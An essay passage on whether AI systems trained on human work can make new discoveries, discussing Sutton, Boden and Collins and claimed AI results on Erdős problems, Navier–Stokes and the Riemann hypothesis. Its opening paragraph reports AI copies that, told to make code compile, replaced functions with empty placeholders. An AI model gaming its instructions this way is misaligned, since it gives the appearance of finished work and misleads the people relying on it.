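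A score lets a system surpass the examples it learned from, but only at what the score measures, so the quality of this work depended heavily on the checks. When Sumner told the copies to get the code to compile, they replaced some functions with empty placeholders, which met the instruction without doing the work. He changed the instructions to prevent this. The finished version passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed.

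### What each position predicts

Philosophers who distinguish understanding from borrowed belief do not predict how well AI will perform. By Hills's test, a system could beat every expert at ordinary cases and still not understand them. Its lack of understanding would show when the cases were changed and it did worse than a good student. Block would say his list machine had no intelligence even if it contained the best possible reply to everything and so conversed better than any human.

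If developers can produce skill by giving a system enough practice and built-in knowledge, as Chollet argues, they should be able to produce superhuman skill at any task for which they can generate enough practice. He would not be surprised if the same system learned an unfamiliar job more slowly than a new employee.

Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that depend on human text, as AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo. If he is right, superhuman AI should appear first in areas where a system can act and see the result. It would count against his view if language models learned new jobs better than systems trained without human text, and kept that lead however much experience both had.

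Gopnik and her colleagues would expect large models to be superhuman in the way a library is. A library contains more than anyone can remember, and a model can also find and rearrange the material in seconds. The persuasion and Bun results fit this view quite well. On this view, people will stay ahead at discovering things nobody has written down, at least until developers build a different kind of system.

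Boyd and colleagues' account suggests paying less attention to whether one model beats one person. A large population of AI systems that quickly copied what worked, varied it and kept the improvements might surpass human societies even if no single system was cleverer than an expert. But if models learned mainly from text by other models and few of them tested anything, their information could go out of date, as it does for the copiers in Rogers's model.

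People who think that prediction leads to knowledge, as Sutskever did in 2023, have the most reason to expect imitation alone to produce superhuman AI. Researchers could use the chess experiment to test this. They could train a model only on games by players below a certain level, then check how it plays in positions where most of those players go wrong, so that copying the majority would fail. If the model still found the right moves, without ever learning from its own results, it would have extrapolated as Sutskever suggested.

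## Whether systems trained on human work have discovered anything new

An imitator can outperform the people it learned from without discovering anything they didn't know. The chess models that outplayed the players whose games they learned from did so mostly by avoiding blunders, which requires no new ideas about chess.

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden separates two senses in which an idea can be new. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Cara's proof that there is no largest prime was creative only in the first sense. Boden also expects a creative idea to be surprising and valuable, since anyone can produce something new by typing at random.

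Both senses are hard to apply to a language model. A teacher can ask Cara what she has read, but outsiders can seldom search a model's training text, which may contain the same idea in a forgotten thesis that uses different terms.

An answer can also be new even when people deserve most of the credit for it. Suppose a mathematician picks a problem that looks ready to be solved, suggests a method and rejects nine wrong answers from a machine. The tenth answer may be new, but the machine did only part of the work. To judge a claimed discovery, we need to know what people already knew, who chose the problem and the approach, who or what checked the answer, and how experts now assess it.

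### Sutton's three steps

In June 2026, Sutton described discovery as three steps, following the psychologist Donald Campbell: producing different options (variation), testing them (evaluation) and keeping the ones that work (selective retention). According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he finds the same steps in evolution, scientific method, planning and reinforcement learning.

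Suppose a proof has 10 steps, and a program guesses each step correctly one time in 10. If it writes whole proofs and tests only the finished ones, one in 10 billion will be correct. If a checker tests every step and the program keeps those that pass, it needs about 10 guesses per step, or 100 in total. Without a checker, the program might still write a correct proof, but nobody would know which one it was.

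Sutton thinks purely generative AI is in this last position. In his view, the good parts of its output usually come from the examples it learned from, and the new parts are random departures from them. This complaint is separate from his argument that such models have no goals. He also grants that systems with added features are capable of "true creativity and true discovery". His examples include AlphaGo, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, and Claude Code. A language model connected to a proof checker would qualify too.

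The Decoder describes his target as models that don't evaluate their own output while they run. That boundary is blurred because a model can write a draft, criticise it and start again in text. The quality of the evaluation matters more than whether there is any, since a model's criticism may repeat the mistake in its draft, whereas a proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on what the model found plausible.

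AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes that proteins fold into, is also on Sutton's list, but it fits his account badly. DeepMind trained it largely on shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades, which is supervised learning. When AlphaFold predicts the shape of a new protein, it estimates how accurate the prediction is but doesn't test it on a real protein. The developers did add a kind of selection during training. They used an earlier version to predict shapes nobody had measured, then trained on the predictions with the highest estimated accuracy. Other people ran the decisive evaluation, a contest using measured shapes they had not yet published.

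If discovery requires a system to evaluate its own results, AlphaFold barely qualifies. It seems to have succeeded because its examples recorded what proteins do. A model trained on measurements of ice will learn about the ice itself, whereas one trained to continue villagers' letters will learn what the villagers believe about it. AlphaFold therefore shows that learning from examples can lead to new facts about nature, but not that learning from people's opinions can.

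### Erdős's problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. According to SoylentNews, the researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

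Marcus's *Erdosgate* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who later said he was excited about tools that help researchers navigate existing knowledge. The model had found these solutions in existing papers rather than working them out itself. The search was still useful, because the paper that solves a problem may describe it in quite different terms. The mathematician Terence Tao considered such searches the most immediate use of AI in his field.

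In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and a diamond made of two unit equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that as n grows, the largest possible number of pairs grows only very slightly faster than n. The model found a way of placing the points that makes the number of pairs grow faster than he conjectured.

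Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, relays the computer scientist Cal Newport's account of how this happened. Most mathematicians who had worked on the conjecture in the previous 80 years believed it and tried to prove it, whereas the model applied and extended known techniques in search of a counterexample. Mathematicians then found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote the proof in a shorter, more standard form. Bloom, who had corrected the claims of the previous October, reviewed the full output. He thought the model succeeded because it continued where people would have given up and had a vast range of techniques to draw on.

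By Boden's standard this was a historical discovery, though it used mostly familiar tools. It was also one success on a problem that happened to suit the method. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on a set of 68 open Erdős problems. In a run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, about 3%, and three other models solved none. Companies rarely announce the problems their models failed to solve, so their announcements don't reveal this success rate.

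### What a proof checker can settle

Most of the later mathematical claims depend on Lean, a programming language in which people or models can write proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of the software, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all.

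Lean checks that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to check that it is the intended statement. Suppose Cara wants to check her theorem that there is no largest prime, but she carelessly defines a prime as any odd number above 1. Lean will accept a proof of her statement because there is no largest odd number. Lean also doesn't check whether the proof is new or explain why the theorem is true.

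### A fluid that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, published as a paper and in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says that 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found the proof.

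The official Navier-Stokes problem allows four kinds of answer. OpenAI claimed two of them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof and says it will not claim the Millennium Prize*. Both allow an outside force to push the fluid. The proof did not settle whether a fluid can break down without such a force, which many mathematicians care more about.

People had also done preparatory work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing breakdowns that use a force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using language models to build on this work. OpenAI began its effort only on 1 September, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports, and Buckmaster suspected that it had benefited from their unpublished research.

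*OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports OpenAI's reply that nothing Buckmaster had typed into its programming tool in the previous two months could have influenced the result. It also says that several groups of experts think the proof only superficially resembles Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. If they are right, the proof is more original than OpenAI's own account suggested, and the company published it without fully understanding what its system had done. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that nobody knows how much the large number of agents helped, but he guesses that organising the work among them contributed less than 10% of the success.

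In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof does not match the paper. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result therefore looks sound, but the proof in the paper may not be the one that Lean checked.

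On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown without any force. The argument relies on a numerical certificate. They had not released it when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* described the paper, so outsiders could not yet check the whole argument.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, without claiming to understand any of them. This is useful evidence about the formal proofs, but it can't show that every theorem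 matches its manuscript's description or that nobody had proved it before. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and mathematicians expect to need years to digest the collection.

Later that month, OpenAI announced that a model had solved half of another Clay Institute problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The first half of the problem is to prove that the theory exists as consistent mathematics, and the second is to show that it predicts no massless particles. A committee of five outside physicists checked that the Lean code addressed the first half, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version of the proof in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not released.

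The proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. This agrees with what Bloom said about the Erdős problem. The model took a known approach further than anyone had had the patience to take it. Witten thinks no such preparation exists for the second half of the problem, so solving it would be better evidence that a model can find an approach of its own.

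### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied a function that starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and that mathematicians extend to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part of s is exactly 1/2.

The positions of these zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below a million. The actual number is 78,498, so the estimate is 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes below x is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π) for every x above about 2,700. When x is a million, that limit is about 550.

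In August 2026, Anthropic said that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company said that the work drew on decades of research by mathematicians, and one commentator told Scientific American that its post gave earlier work due credit. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean.

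The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separate checkers tested the exported proof. Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed the statement, but the communities describe how they confirmed it.

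Alpöge chose the problem and the approach. He started from two ideas, one of them already new, that he had seen work together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes his account of what came next. The argument needed a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge says Claude made tens of such contributions and "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

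We have only his word for this division of labour, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But it would be odd for a mathematician to invent a story that gives him less credit. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

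The proof also meets Boden's requirement of surprise. Almost everyone believed the hypothesis, but hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050. In Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford called the weaker October result a colossal shock and the new proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

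It is less clear how new the ideas are. In March, Tao had said a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. After seeing a breakdown of the proof, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years. He is describing an enormous combination of existing work, which may also include the kind of connection Tao meant. On 25 November, Anthropic released a 76,000-line version of the proof, less than half a percent of the original length, so mathematicians may find out fairly soon.

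Several critics deny that AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a mathematical achievement. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the result to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

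These critics have a good point about what mathematicians want. James Maynard of Oxford said that they had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true, and a reader who trusts the Lean check without following the proof is like the man in Locke's example who takes a theorem on trust from a mathematician. But a result can be new even if people don't understand it, and nobody knew that the hypothesis was true until November. The number theorist Frank Calegari made a similar distinction when he imagined a library of every possible book and said that Alpöge had found the volume containing the proof. The comparison understates how difficult the search was. Such a library is so large that nobody could find a proof of this length by picking books at random, so the search must have used a great deal of mathematics.

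In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. The comparison holds in that a reliable test, rather than human approval, showed whether the machine was right. But AlphaGo chose its move without help, even about which part of the board to consider.

The Riemann proof refutes the claim that systems trained on human work can never produce anything historically new. It is consistent with Sutton's view, since he had already allowed that a model with a checker could discover things. It also doesn't show that predicting text would have been enough, because a mathematician guided the model and Lean could reject its mistakes.

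### Where nothing checks the answer

Results outside mathematics are much harder to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If a model repeats unpublished work that a user told it about, its answer will wrongly appear new when checked against the published literature. To settle who discovered what, someone would have to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude later produced, and check whether any of the group's findings could have reached the model that Anthropic used.

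Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer their own answers. Still, we would expect this failure from Sutton's account, because the agents had plenty of variation but a weak means of evaluating it. They could tell whether their code ran, but no program could check whether an experiment answered the question or whether a finding was worth reporting.

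### Collins on new language

Harry Collins, a sociologist who studies how scientists work, thinks the difficulty goes deeper. His September 2026 argument can be set out like this.

1. In some fields, scientists already agree on what exists and what counts as data. A computer can make discoveries there, including some that people could not make.
2. At the frontier, scientists first have to decide what to look for and what counts as a result, and they need new language to do it.
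3. New language develops in groups of people, and individuals learn it by taking part in what the group says and does.
4. A language model works from language that groups have already produced, and it doesn't take part.
5. So a language model cannot do frontier science.

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins gives the example of BACON, a program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws in the 1980s. BACON's data already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations to trust and what to look for in them. Collins puts chess, protein folding and mathematical problems in the first group of fields, so he can accept AlphaFold and the proofs above without changing his mind.

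The history of oxygen supports his second step. In 1774, Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned brightly. He believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, so he called the gas "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier then studied the same gas, decided that burning things combine with it, and named it oxygen. Priestley had described the gas in terms of a theory that it helped to overturn, and a model trained on the chemistry books of 1774 would presumably have done the same.

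The best reply is that someone can discover something without belonging to the group that later develops the terms for it. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but almost nobody saw their importance until 1900, 16 years after his death. Biologists began to speak of genes only after that. Collins would prefer to say that the community established Mendel's laws in 1900. That usage is reasonable, but then step 5 means only that a model can't make scientists accept its results, which leaves open whether it could produce the results they come to accept.

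Step 4 is also less secure than it looks. Collins argues that discovery requires involvement with practising scientists, and Alpöge spent months working with Claude. Within a conversation, a model can use a term that a scientist has just coined, or suggest one of its own. But nobody has clearly shown a model drawing a distinction that scientists in a laboratory had not thought of and then came to need. Such a case would be much stronger evidence against Collins than another theorem would.

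### Tests with a cut-off date

None of these cases shows how much of the answer was already in the training text. One remedy is to test systems on unpublished results. For a test called First Proof, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians took ten research problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI systems a week to solve them. Harvey (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* that OpenAI solved five. The systems could not have looked up the answers, but they had been trained on recent mathematics, perhaps including the same mathematicians' earlier papers, so most of the ideas they needed may already have been published.

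Hassabis has proposed a stricter test. Developers would train a model only on text from before about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

This would be a better test of originality because the answer could not be anywhere in the training text. Examiners would also know the right answer already, so they would not have to wait years for experts to assess an unfamiliar proof. They would choose the problem in advance, which would prevent anyone from trying many problems and reporting only the one that worked. And because they could search everything the model had learned from, they could measure how far its answer went beyond the closest published work.

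Examiners could test a model trained only on texts from before general relativity by asking how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. In a 1911 paper, Einstein calculated that light passing the sun's edge would bend by about 0.83 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gives about 1.75. A model that answered 0.83 might have copied the paper, but one that answered 1.75 and could derive the number would have found something that its sources did not contain. Examiners could also ask about Mercury. Astronomers already knew that the planet's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

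The examiners would have to avoid giving the answer away, for example by asking whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time, which was Einstein's main idea. Text written after 1911 can also get into the training data through modern introductions to old books or misdated scans, so they would need to check that the model had no information about later events.

Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained small models on historical text with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, mainly so that historians can study how people of those periods wrote and thought. Models like these could not be expected to produce relativity, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model, and a developer who wanted to add reinforcement learning would have to write exercises that contained no later physics.

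A failure would therefore be hard to interpret unless the examiners also trained a second model of the same size on text up to, say, 1925, when many books explained relativity. If the second model couldn't use the theory either, the first model's failure would show only that both were too weak. If the second could use the theory but the first couldn't discover it, the examiners would have measured the gap between learning an idea from others and discovering it.
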